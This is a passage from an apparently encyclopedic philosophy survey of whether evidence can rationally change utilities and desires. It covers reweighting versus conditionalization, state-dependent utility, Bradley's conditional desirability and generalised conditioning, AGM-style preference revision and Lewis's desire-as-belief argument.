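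This matters in Jeffrey's theory, where states have desirabilities just as acts do. A walker who has conditionalized on the forecast values "it rains and I take my umbrella" and "it stays dry and I take my umbrella" equally, at 6 each. The reweighter values them at 1.2 and 4.8. The two walkers make the same choice about the umbrella but would react differently to news about the weather. The equivalence therefore holds for choices between Savage-style acts, but not for everything Jeffrey counts as a preference.

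### One outcome with two utilities

Suppose a friend offers the walker a free coffee tomorrow and lets her choose whether she gets it if today is rainy or if today is dry. She enjoys coffee just as much whatever the weather was the day before. After the forecast, she should choose the dry-weather offer. If she has conditionalized, her reason is that she now thinks dry weather is four times as likely as rain. If she has reweighted, she still thinks the two are equally likely, so her reason must be that the coffee is worth four times as much to her if today stays dry.

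So reweighting gives the same outcome different utilities in different states, which economists call state-dependent utility. The walker could reply that coffee after a dry day and coffee after a wet day are different outcomes, each with a single utility, just as lemonade in hot weather is a different outcome from lemonade in cold weather. But heat makes lemonade more refreshing, while yesterday's weather doesn't change today's coffee. She would have to start caring about yesterday's weather for its own sake, and the forecast gives her no reason to.

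Savage's formula excludes reweighting because it gives each outcome one utility, u(x), regardless of the state. Applied to the walker's choices after the forecast, it yields a credence of 0.8 in dry weather and a constant liking for coffee. His axioms alone don't require this interpretation. State Neutrality requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and she does. If she prefers coffee to tea, she prefers it in both rain and dry weather. Another axiom requires that her choice of which event to stake a prize on not depend on the prize. She satisfies that too, since she would also rather stake a cake on dry weather.

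Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that no such axiom could help because the axioms restrict only preferences, and both descriptions of the agent produce the same preferences. The assumption that utility does not vary with the state is therefore a convention, as the economist Edi Karni has also argued, and observing more choices of this kind would not confirm it.

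The convention is not always sensible, either. An extra thousand pounds may be worth much less to someone when she is too ill to enjoy it, or much more if she needs it for treatment. Describing the outcomes in more detail can allow for this, but it brings back impossible combinations like hot-weather lemonade on a cold day. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* instead gives axioms for agents whose preferences among outcomes vary with the event. Their representation allows more than one probability function, so they need a separate economic argument for choosing one. Some state-dependent utilities are reasonable, but the walker's are odd because they change whenever she hears a forecast.

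### Many probability functions for one set of preferences

Likelihood reweighting is a special case of a more general exchange. If p is the probability function in Savage's representation and q is any other that gives every state a positive probability, then for every state s and outcome x,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [(p(s) / q(s)) × u(x)].

Replacing p with q and multiplying the utilities in each state by p(s) / q(s) doesn't change the expected utility of any act. In the walker's case, p is her credence after the forecast and q her credence before it, so the ratio is P(s given E) / P(s), which equals P(E given s) / P(E). But q needn't be anyone's earlier credence. Baccelli points out that one could give every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms the same uniform probabilities and attribute all their differences to utility.

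He illustrates this with a currency example from Schervish and colleagues. Suppose an investor is indifferent between receiving $1 if a certain event happens and receiving $1 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Now suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Then she is also indifferent between €2 if the event happens and €1 if it doesn't, since each is worth $2. Someone who assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/3. The same preferences yield two probabilities, depending on which currency one treats as fixed in value.

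We cannot even tell from the walker's choices which states she thinks possible. Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that a state has no effect on her choices if she gives it zero probability, or if she gives it positive probability but values every outcome in it equally. If her choices never depend on what would happen in a hurricane, she may be sure there won't be one, or she may think that nothing would matter to her if there were.

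The student is harder to redescribe, because she can influence whether she passes. Suppose someone wants to multiply her probability of passing by r and her probability of failing by t, and adjust the utilities to compensate. The new probabilities must sum to 1 whether she revises or not, so 0.9r + 0.1t = 1 and 0.5r + 0.5t = 1. The only solution is r = t = 1, which leaves her probabilities unchanged. Baccelli proves more generally that when an agent's acts give rise to enough different probability distributions over the states, no rival description with state-dependent utilities is available. The proof assumes that each state has one multiplier for all acts. If utilities can depend on acts and states together, as they did when the student multiplied a pass by 0.44 or 0.1, rival descriptions become possible again.

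In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, preferences may also fail to determine a single probability function, but for a different reason. Suppose that, before the forecast, the walker thinks she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. We can multiply the probability of each possibility by 0.1 × Des + 0.45, where Des is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number, without changing her preferences.

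| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, with umbrella | 0.25 | 6 | 0.2625 | 5.71 |
| Dry, with umbrella | 0.25 | 6 | 0.2625 | 5.71 |
| Rain, without umbrella | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Dry, without umbrella | 0.25 | 10 | 0.3625 | 6.90 |

For every proposition A, the new desirability is then

Des_new(A) = Des(A) / (0.1 × Des(A) + 0.45).

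This increases whenever Des(A) does, so the ranking of propositions stays the same. But the probability of dry weather has risen from 0.5 to 0.625. Both descriptions give her the same preferences, but only in the second does she think dry weather more likely than rain.

These changes, called fractional linear transformations, use a multiplier of the form c × Des + d, which must be positive for every proposition. If there is no limit to how good or bad a proposition can be, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so c must be 0 and the agent's probabilities are unique. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* covers the cases with and without such a limit. These transformations do not justify putting the forecast into the utilities, because their multipliers depend only on how desirable a possibility is. Having an umbrella in rain and having one in dry weather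 are equally desirable, so they get the same multiplier, but the forecast has a likelihood of 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other.

### Whether preferences reveal real beliefs

Traders who price financial products routinely move differences in value into the probabilities. Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.25 and an extra dollar is worth three times as much to investors in a recession as in good times. Since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1, a trader can get the same relative prices by treating a recession and good times as equally likely and an extra dollar as equally valuable in both. These "risk-neutral probabilities" make the calculations easier, and nobody takes them to mean that the trader thinks a recession is 50% likely.

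It is less obvious what makes one description of the walker correct. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the preferences that let us represent someone as having probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, give an example that replaces each probability p below 1 with 1 / (1 − p) − 2. A credence of 0.8 in dry weather becomes 3, and a credence of 0.2 in rain becomes −0.75. The order is the same, so both sets of numbers fit someone who would rather stake a prize on dry weather than on rain. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all such representations are real. On this view, a person can really think dry weather more likely than rain, but not 0.6 more likely.

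Meacham and Weisberg reply that the sizes of these differences help explain how people behave. Someone will choose immediately between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on the president being an alien, but will hesitate between the president being an alien and the vice-president being one. Reweighting makes things worse for Zynda because it doesn't preserve even the order of likelihood. After the forecast, the walker thinks dry weather more likely than rain on one description and equally likely on the other. If the only real facts were those the two descriptions share, there would be no fact about whether the forecast had made her expect dry weather.

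Meacham and Weisberg argue that one should not infer an agent's state of mind from a representation. A cash machine's behaviour fits the description of a bank teller who never gets tired, but there is no teller inside. If Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept his own preferences, the usual representation theorems would represent him exactly as before. They conclude that finding out what people's beliefs and desires are like is a job for psychology, and emphasize that beliefs are connected with emotion, perception and memory as well as with choice.

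These connections help to tell the two walkers apart. If it rains, the conditionalizer will be surprised, since she thought rain only 20% likely. The reweighter should be no more surprised than if a coin had landed heads. They would also give different answers if asked how likely rain was. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks when alternative representations are different psychological models and when they are the same model in different notation. If surprise and sincere answers count as evidence, the walkers differ psychologically, and ordinary people who hear a forecast are much more like the conditionalizer. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence can't use this argument, but choices alone can't show that the walker has changed her utilities either.

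### Why reweighting cannot reverse a taste

Reweighting changes how much each state counts in a decision, but not what the agent would choose if she were sure which state was actual. In rain, taking the umbrella was better than leaving it by 6 to 0, and is now better by 1.2 to 0. In dry weather, leaving it was better by 10 to 6, and is now better by 8 to 4.8. A likelihood can't be negative, so multiplying by one never reverses the order of two outcomes within a state, though a likelihood of 0 makes the agent indifferent between them.

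The relative sizes of the gaps also stay the same wherever the likelihood is positive. As a result, Baccelli points out, if utilities may vary with the state, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's probabilities from her choices, but we can still infer nearly everything decision theorists usually want to know about her desires, at least in states that affect her choices.

If utilities may also vary with the act, we can learn less from an agent's choices. In one of Baccelli's examples, an act pays 49, 25 or 1 with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. If the agent's utility equals the payment, the act is worth as much to her as 25 for certain. It is still worth 25 for certain if her utility for this act is the square root of the payment and the probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, because the expected utility is then 5, the square root of 25. For another act, her utility might be the logarithm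 of the payment. The gaps in utility between payments then vary from act to act, although a larger payment is still better than a smaller one on each scale.

Suppose the walker's tastes change and she comes to love being out in the rain, so that leaving the umbrella in rain is worth 9 to her instead of 0. She will now leave it at home even if she is certain of a downpour. No forecast could have had this effect, whether she put it into her probabilities or her utilities. We can therefore test whether her tastes have changed by asking what she would do if she knew it was going to rain.

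Reweighting states can reverse an agent's preference between acts when the agent already had opposite preferences in different states. If we represent the businessman who gave away his fortune as learning H, then he already preferred to give the money away if H was true, and learning H shifts all the weight to the states where it is. On that representation, his reversal is not a counterexample. But if there was no H conditional on which he already had that preference, reweighting can't explain what happened to him. The diner who discovers that she likes durian can be represented in the same way, provided that the states specify how much durian is worth to her.

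Reversing a preference within a state requires different multipliers for different outcomes. In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (1997), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a rule that allows this. He considers a man who cares only about owning three cars, with 0.1 of his total utility coming from a Rolls-Royce, 0.2 from a Maserati and 0.7 from a Ford. If we learn that he gets no pleasure from British cars, we set the Rolls-Royce to 0 and rescale the others to sum to 1, as in conditionalization. The Ford's share rises to 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If the Rolls-Royce had started at 0.3, the Maserati at 0.2 and the Ford at 0.5, the order of the Rolls-Royce and the Maserati would have reversed. But the evidence here is about the man's tastes, not about the world. Shoham makes the same distinction using a dinner guest, whose utility for beef we might estimate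 after learning that the starter is salmon mousse or after learning that he is a vegetarian. If we find out what the guest has always liked, our beliefs about him change, but his utilities do not.

The graduate who expects to care more about security by the time she is forty faces a real reversal in her ranking of the two careers. Both are fully described lives, so no uncertainty remains for a likelihood to reweight, and multiplying both present utilities by the same positive number will always leave acting ahead. The equivalence between the two ways of updating applies to the most ordinary evidence, including weather forecasts, but it gives her no reason to adopt her later ranking. Anyone who thinks she should adopt it needs a rule for how evidence bears on what she values, not only on how much weight to give each state.

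## Rules for updating desires

Bradley has worked out a detailed rule for changing desires in response to evidence, analogous to conditionalization for credences. An agent who learns something adopts the desires she already had on the supposition that it was true. Bradley states the rule in Jeffrey's framework, where desirability depends partly on beliefs, so the rule can change desirabilities without changing any utilities.

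### Desires on a supposition

In one of Bradley's examples, a guest is deciding which wine to take to a dinner party. She prefers white if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat, and she can phone to find out. Suppose she cares only about the meal and the wine, and the four combinations are equally likely and have the desirabilities below. By Jeffrey's formula, the averages are the desirabilities of fish, meat, white and red.

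| | White | Red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Meat | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before she phones, she is indifferent between the two wines. But she can already consider how much she wants white on the supposition that there will be fish. Bradley calls this its conditional desirability and defines it as

v(X|A) = v(AX) − v(A) + v(T),

where AX is the proposition that A and X are both true, and T is a tautology, which here has a desirability of 0. White given fish therefore has a desirability of 4 − 1 + 0 = 3, and red given fish has −2 − 1 + 0 = −3.

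The formula subtracts v(A) because the news that there will be fish with white wine is partly news about the fish. Bradley gives the example of learning that friends have arranged a picnic and that the day will be sunny. Together, these two pieces of news are worth more than the sum of their separate values, because each makes the other more welcome. But their joint value equals the value of learning about the sun plus the value of then learning about the picnic.

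Bradley also gives a rough money-pump argument, which treats desirabilities as prices in pounds. Suppose the guest would pay £4 for fish with white wine and £1 for fish, but only £2 for white wine given fish. A dealer could sell her the combination for £4 and buy back its parts for £1 and £2, so she would lose £1 and gain nothing. Bradley admits that nobody can really buy and sell truths, and that money doesn't have constant utility.

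His rule, which he calls classical conditioning, is that an agent who learns A, and nothing beyond A, adopts her old conditional attitudes as her new ones:

q(X) = p(X|A) and w(X) = v(X|A),

where q and w are her new probability and desirability functions. When the hosts tell the guest that they are serving fish, white rises from 0 to 3 and red falls from 0 to −3, so she takes white. Her desires for the wines have changed, but the relative values of the full outcomes have not. Fish with white wine has gone from 4 to 3 and fish with red from −2 to −3, which leaves the gap between them at 6. Both have dropped by 1, the value she gave to the news about fish, because that is no longer news. She has learned which wine suits the meal, much as the lottery player learned which ticket would win.

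A conditional desire, in this sense, is part of what the agent wants now. Bradley's *Conditional desirability* (1999) distinguishes it from the attitude she would acquire if she learned that the condition was true. For example, the graduate expects to care more about security at forty. If she conditions on that forecast, she still values acting above the civil service, by 8 to 4, even though she can correctly predict that her ranking will reverse.

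Bradley takes another distinction from the decision theorist James Joyce, between supposing that something is in fact true and supposing that it had been true when it wasn't. Conditional desirability concerns only the first kind of supposition. Someone planning her finances may suppose that she won't be able to pay next month's rent. She should keep as many of her other beliefs as she can, and not imagine that an inheritance will save her. But if she supposes that it had rained yesterday, when it didn't, she may have to give up her belief that she went for a walk in the park.

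### Where to put the zero

Jeffrey and Joyce use a simpler formula, in which the desirability of X given A is v(AX). Under this formula, the guest who learns that there will be fish values white at 4 and red at −2, so the gap is again 6. Bradley shows that both formulas fit the same conditional preferences. He accepts that rationality could not require using one rather than the other, but prefers his own for other reasons.

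One reason to prefer Bradley's formula is that a tautology is never news, and on his formula its desirability stays at 0 whatever the agent supposes. The desirability of fish is likewise 0 on the supposition that there will be fish. Another reason concerns independence. Suppose two unrelated gifts are worth 5 each and 10 together. Given that someone is getting the first, the second is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on Bradley's formula, the same as before. On the other formula it is worth 10, as if the first gift had doubled the value of the second.

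Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that learning that a proposition is true generally does change its desirability, contrary to an assumption that David Lewis made in an argument about desires and beliefs. With Bradley, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), he derives this from Jeffrey's formula. In the guest's case, the formula gives

v(fish) × p(fish) + v(meat) × p(meat) = v(T).

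As the probability of fish approaches 1, the second term approaches 0, so the desirability of fish must approach that of the tautology. If the tautology's desirability stays at 0, the desirability of fish falls from 1 to 0 as the guest becomes certain of fish.

Schwarz replies that the conclusion depends on keeping the tautology at 0. If the guest instead keeps the values of the four combinations, the desirability of fish stays at 1, and that of the tautology rises from 0 to 1 when she becomes certain of fish. She can't keep both the four values and the zero, but choosing between them is only choosing a scale, and Schwarz compares the dispute to arguing over whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Bradley's formula is better suited to asking how much someone would pay for white wine once she knows there will be fish, and Jeffrey's to asking how happy she would be to learn that she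 is getting both.

Joyce has a further reason to prefer v(AX), which Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, discusses. A woman has to choose between birding and surfing without knowing whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Suppose that binoculars have a probability of 0.6 whatever she chooses, and that the four possible outings have these values:

| | Binoculars (probability 0.6) | Wetsuit (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
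|---|---|---|---|
| Go birding | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Go surfing | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Joyce thinks that such a choice involves comparing desirabilities on two different suppositions, which requires a common zero. Bradley's conditional desirabilities don't have one. The conditional desirability of binoculars given birding is 8 − 5.6 = 2.4, and that of a wetsuit given surfing is 10 − 4 = 6. These numbers measure how much difference the equipment would make to each outing, so the larger one is no reason to go surfing. Bradley replies that she can work out 5.6 and 4 from the values she now gives to the four outings, without comparing anything across suppositions. He allows that people can make such comparisons, but thinks they need at least rough numerical desirabilities first, and that a theory therefore shouldn't derive the numbers from the comparisons.

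Joyce and Bradley agree that she should go birding. The choice between their formulas also doesn't affect whether the guest's phone call changed her utilities, because the gap between the two fish meals is 6 on both.

### Generalised conditioning

Experience often changes people's attitudes without making them certain of anything. Jeffrey had a rule for such changes in belief, and Bradley extends it to desire. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. In the guest's case, these are "fish" and "meat". If her attitudes to them change from p and v to q and w, the rest of her attitudes should change as follows:

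q(X) = Σ p(X|Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ|X).

The first equation is Jeffrey's rule for updating beliefs. The second changes the desirability of each combination that includes fish by the same amount as the desirability of fish itself, and likewise for meat. The desirability of a wine is then the average desirability of its combinations with the possible meals, weighted by their new probabilities.

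Suppose that the hosts don't answer the phone, but a friend's guess raises the guest's credence in fish to 0.75. To apply the second equation, she needs new desirabilities for fish and meat. Bradley argues that a change in probabilities alone should not affect how much better one is than the other. He would much rather teach an advanced course in decision theory than an introductory one in logic, and rumours about what the head of department intends should not alter the size of this preference. So he subtracts the same amount from each element of the partition:

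w(Aᵢ) = v(Aᵢ) − k, where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ) − v(T).

The number k measures how much better the world has turned out than the agent expected. Here k = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) − 0 = 0.5, so the utility of fish falls to 0.5 and that of meat to −1.5.

But the equations also allow the desirabilities to change when the probabilities do not. Suppose the desirability of fish rises from 1 to 3 and that of meat falls from −1 to −3, while each remains 50% likely. The table compares this with the guest's other two updates.

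| | At first | She learns "fish" | Fish becomes 75% likely | Fish rises to 3, meat falls to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with white | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Fish with red | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Meat with white | −4 | ruled out | −4.5 | −6 |
| Meat with red | 2 | ruled out | 1.5 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |

When fish becomes more likely, all four combinations drop by 0.5 and the gaps between them stay the same. Fish with white still beats meat with red by 2, but in the last column it does so by 6. The gap between the two fish meals is still 6, so this isn't a change of scale. She has also become indifferent between red wine with fish and red wine with meat, though she used to prefer the meat by 4. Since the meal and the wine are all she cares about, these are fully described outcomes, and their relative values have changed.

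The wines themselves are still at 0 in the last column. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, simplifies the second equation for cases like this one, where no probabilities change:

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ|X).

White goes equally often with fish, which has gained 2, and with meat, which has lost 2, so the effects cancel out. If the guest had thought that anyone who brought white wine would probably be eating fish, white would have become more desirable too.

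### What stays rigid

All three of the guest's updates leave something unchanged. White given fish has a desirability of 3 at first, and it still has 3 in the last column, where it is 6 − 3. Bradley calls this condition rigidity:

w(X|Aᵢ) = v(X|Aᵢ) for every proposition X and every Aᵢ in the partition.

If an agent's conditional desires are rigid, so are her conditional beliefs, and Bradley proves that she must then change her attitudes by generalised conditioning. His representation theorem reaches a similar result from preferences alone. It applies when an agent's preferences satisfy Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, and have no upper or lower limit, both before and after the change. If her preferences on the supposition of each Aᵢ also stay the same, then applying generalised conditioning to any pair of functions p and v that represents her old preferences gives a pair that represents her new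 ones. So a guest who changes her mind about fish and meat, but not about which wine she would rather have with either, must follow this rule to be coherent.

The theorem does not show that conditional preferences ought to stay the same. Bradley argues that they should because a supposition already takes full account of the thing supposed. When the guest asks which wine she would prefer if there were fish, it shouldn't matter how likely fish is. Bradley doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because evidence about A can also be evidence about what else would be true if A were. For example, if a man decides to take the bus, an onlooker may infer that he knows it is reliable, and so think he is less likely to be late if he takes it. Bradley therefore suggests that the theorem may describe when the rule applies without justifying it for every case.

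Rigidity can also fail because of how someone learns something. If a person discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it, their attitudes may change in ways that have nothing to do with the proposition "there is a snake in the house". Bradley excludes such effects because he wants to model only what follows from the content of the news and the agent's existing attitudes. Grief may have similarly affected the mourner who lost his taste for parties.

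The choice between the two formulas for conditional desirability matters here. On Jeffrey's formula, rigidity would require the desirability of fish with white to stay at 4, and that of every other combination to stay fixed too, so no utility could change. On Bradley's formula, all the fish meals can rise by 2 and all the meat meals fall by 2. Bradley counts this as an advantage. Someone who decides to get fit may come to want a long walk to work more than she did, while her desire to phone her mother, given that she is walking, stays the same. Schwarz's point is correct when an agent learns a single proposition, because the two formulas then differ by a constant. When two or more possibilities remain open, the constant can change by a different amount for each, which affects how the agent ranks full outcomes.

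### Where the new desirabilities come from

Generalised conditioning thus allows utilities to be revised, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify raising the desirability of fish to 3. Bradley distinguishes preference changes caused by changes in belief from those caused by changes in taste, and concentrates on belief. He gives an equation for the new desirabilities of fish and meat when only beliefs change, but when tastes change, the agent has to supply the new desirabilities herself. The graduate could supply her present ranking of the two careers or the one she will have at forty, and the rule would work out the rest of her desires equally well from either.

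The rule also doesn't favour one direction of change over another. Bradley proves that whenever generalised conditioning leads from one set of attitudes to another, it also leads back, provided that every element of the partition still has a positive probability. This helps someone who discovers that her evidence was misleading and wants to undo its effects. But it also means a cult recruit could follow the rule when he comes to value obedience above everything else, and follow it again when he recovers.

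With a fine enough partition, the rule permits any coherent change. If the partition consists of the guest's four combinations, every combination Aᵢ in which she has wine X already includes X, so XAᵢ is simply Aᵢ. The second equation becomes

w(X) = Σ w(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ|X),

which is Jeffrey's formula for desirability at a single time. Her old desires have dropped out. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's general result that some partition will turn any pair of probability and desirability functions into any other. The rule constrains an agent only once she has settled which of her attitudes the experience affected directly.

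Jeffrey's rule for beliefs has the same limitation. It doesn't specify how confident a guest should become that fish will be served after hearing a friend's guess, and most philosophers don't reject it for that reason. Bradley accepts that people must use judgement to settle this, and describes the various forms of conditioning as tools in what Jeffrey called "the art of judgement". This defence is reasonable for a theory of how attitudes fit together. It helps less with the question of whether evidence should change utilities, because if the guest simply finds that she cares more about fish than she did, it isn't clear what would count as her being right. By contrast, one can check whether the friend's guesses about menus are usually right.

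### Changing one preference at a time

Another approach starts from a ranking of alternatives instead of numerical desirabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted it from the AGM theory of belief change, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In that theory, someone who accepts a new belief that conflicts with her old ones gives up no more of them than she has to, and Hansson treats preferences the same way.

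Grüne-Yanoff compares this model with Bradley's, using the example of a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one. After sampling the menus, she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan. She can't simply add this preference to the others, because her preferences would then be circular. She can restore a consistent strict ranking in three ways.

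| New ranking, best first | Comparisons that change |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's model excludes the last ranking because it reverses all three of her old preferences when reversing two would have been enough. The model leaves the other two rankings open unless she specifies which preferences should give way first. Bradley's rule excludes none of the three, because she can apply it only after assigning new desirabilities to all three restaurants, and those already settle the new ranking.

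Grüne-Yanoff bases his main criticisms on this. He considers Bradley's model unrealistic because a change of mind often begins with a single comparison. For example, his favourite lunch place has 23 items on its menu, and if he changes his mind about which of two he prefers, he wants to know what to do about the rest. He also thinks the model leaves out how one reversal spreads to other preferences, which he considers an important part of preference change.

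Another criticism is that Bradley's model neglects information the agent already has. Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism, on which she may keep an old preference unless she has a good reason to give it up. Changing preferences takes effort, and trying to stop wanting something can take a lot. Old preferences may also preserve the results of reasoning she has since forgotten, and she needs some stability to carry out long-term plans. Applying the principle requires knowing which new ranking is closest to the old one, but Bradley's model has no measure of closeness.

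One could add a measure of how close the rankings are, but Grüne-Yanoff argues that this may lead to bad advice. Counting the restaurants whose desirability changes makes the first two rankings the closest, as in Hansson's model. Adding up the sizes of the changes makes all three equally close, on his assumptions. The first measure fails when there is a fourth restaurant, say a Danish one that she ranked last. She could move the Afghan restaurant to just below the Chinese one or to the bottom. The measure treats these moves as equal because each changes the desirability of only one restaurant, but the first alters two comparisons and the second alters three.

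An agent's preferences may also be incomplete. A diner who has never compared the Afghan and Chinese restaurants has no preference between them to revise when her other preferences change. Hansson's model doesn't require her to hold every preference that follows from her others. Bradley can represent an undecided agent by a set of probability and desirability functions, but each function in the set ranks the restaurants transitively, so if they all rank Afghan above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese, they all rank Afghan above Chinese.

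Conservatism is sensible for someone who has no idea why her preference changed, but the diner sampled the menus. She has reason to lower the Afghan restaurant if its food was worse than she remembered, or to raise the Chinese restaurant if its food was surprisingly good, and in either case to leave the other two in order. Bradley's model can represent this difference because she can supply a lower desirability for one restaurant or a higher one for the other. Counting changed comparisons treats the two cases alike. And if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants share a chef, a bad meal at one is a reason to think less of both, which favours the ranking that Hansson's model excludes. Grüne-Yanoff discusses the shared chef and concedes that the model can't easily handle it. He also grants that it has trouble with preferences that depend on beliefs about means to an end, and that it lacks the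 information about strengths of belief and desire that Bradley's has.

It is also doubtful whether the diner's utilities have changed. By sampling the food, she may only have learned what she would enjoy, as with the first bite of durian. Grüne-Yanoff, however, classifies her case as a pure change of preference, meaning that no change in belief caused it.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, make the choice among revisions in ranking-based models more systematic by supposing that an agent also ranks her comparisons by how much she wants to keep them. If the diner cares more about keeping "Afghan over Bangladeshi" than "Bangladeshi over Chinese", she ends up with Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If she cares more about the second, she ends up with Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. If she cares about them equally, she gives up both and keeps only her new preference.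 Haret and Wallner prove that any method of revision that satisfies their postulates works as if such a ranking guided it. They deliberately set aside where the new preference comes from and assume that the agent must accept it.

*Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) applies the idea of minimal change to ordinary evidence, such as the news that some event has occurred. In its theory, an agent trusts some of her preferences more than others and holds those fixed when she revises the rest. If she trusts her conditional preferences and her preferences over acts that have the same outcome in every state, the only permissible revision is the one that conditionalization would produce. If she gives priority to certain unconditional preferences instead, her revision can differ from conditionalization. For instance, a guest who was determined to stay indifferent between white and red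 wine would have to give up her preference for white with fish when she learned that the hosts were serving fish. That seems perverse here, because her indifference depended on not knowing what the meal would be. An argument for revising utilities would need a case in which the evidence gives the agent reason to distrust the conditional preference itself.

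## Whether desires answer to evidence about what is good

Bradley's rule leaves the agent to supply the new desirabilities herself when her tastes change. If desires depend on beliefs about what is good, evidence could supply them instead:

1. A rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good.
2. Evidence can change how strongly she believes that something is good.
3. So evidence can require her to change her desires.

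This argument would apply to every desire, not only desires for unfamiliar fruit or future careers, but only when the evidence bears on value. Philosophers call its first premise desire-as-belief.

In *Desire as belief* (first published in 1988), Lewis (1999) introduces the subject with a hiring decision. You must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume says that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires, like warm ones, can move people. This reply leaves open whether anyone could rationally have the belief without the cold desire.

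Lewis formulates the opposing view as an equation. If desirability runs from 0 to 1 and things are simply good or not good, then for every proposition A,

Des(A) = P(A is good).

The right-hand side is the agent's degree of belief that A is good, not a belief that A is good to some degree. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, explains why the second reading fails. Suppose that someone could desire A to degree x only if she were certain that A's goodness was x. If she thought its goodness was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, she would presumably desire it to degree 0.5. She would then have to be certain that its goodness was 0.5, even though she is sure that it is either 0.9 or 0.1.

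The equation doesn't commit anyone to objective values. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson point out that "A is good" could mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. They also treat the thesis as a requirement of rationality, which a follower of Hume could accept.

### Lewis's argument

*Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1996) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the council will build a bridge and a 50% chance that a bridge would be good, and she treats the two as independent.

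| | A bridge would be good | A bridge would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council doesn't build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her credence that a bridge would be good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 on the supposition that the council builds one. She then consults a completely reliable register, which lists every project that the council will build or that would be good. The bridge is on it, so at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, and the other three cases now have a probability of 1/3 each. Her credence that a bridge would be good has risen to 2/3. Given that the council builds it, however, her credence is (1/3) / (2/3), which is still 1/2.

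According to desire-as-belief, the desirability of the bridge is now 2/3, and it would fall to 1/2 if she learned that the council was going to build it. There is no contradiction yet. Lewis gets one by adding the invariance assumption, which is that learning that A is true does not change A's desirability. Together with the thesis, it implies

P(A is good given A) = P(A is good).

The resident satisfied this equation before she read the register but violates it afterwards, even though she conditionalized correctly on unobjectionable evidence. So she can't satisfy the thesis, invariance and conditionalization together. Lewis concludes that the thesis is false.

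*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) uses the evidence that A and "A is good" are not both true. When the resident learns this, her credence that a bridge would be good falls to 1/3, and her credence that it would be good given that the council builds it falls to 0. The argument works for anyone who gives some credence to each of the three remaining combinations of A and "A is good". Requiring the two credences to be only approximately equal doesn't help, because the gap between them can be large.

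Invariance is plausible at first, since a cure for malaria would seem no less good once someone had found it. Lewis defends it by considering propositions so specific that they settle every relevant question, including what is good. He thinks an agent values such a proposition according to the view of goodness it includes. If pain were the only good and everyone were about to be in excruciating pain, he says, that would be good. He is almost certain that this is not the case, but that affects only how probable he thinks it is, not how much he values it.

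### Letting "good" change its content

Lewis assumes that "a bridge would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the resident reads the register. In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Hájek and Pettit accept his proof on that assumption but deny that his opponents have to make it. On some theories, what "good" means depends on the speaker's state of mind. If so, the line between the table's two columns can move when the resident's credences change, and her credence that a bridge would be good need not rise to 2/3.

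Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any strength of desire, one can find some proposition with a matching probability. Suppose the resident desires the bridge to degree 0.3. The proposition that she will draw a red ball from an urn with three red balls out of ten has that probability, but it has nothing to do with goodness.

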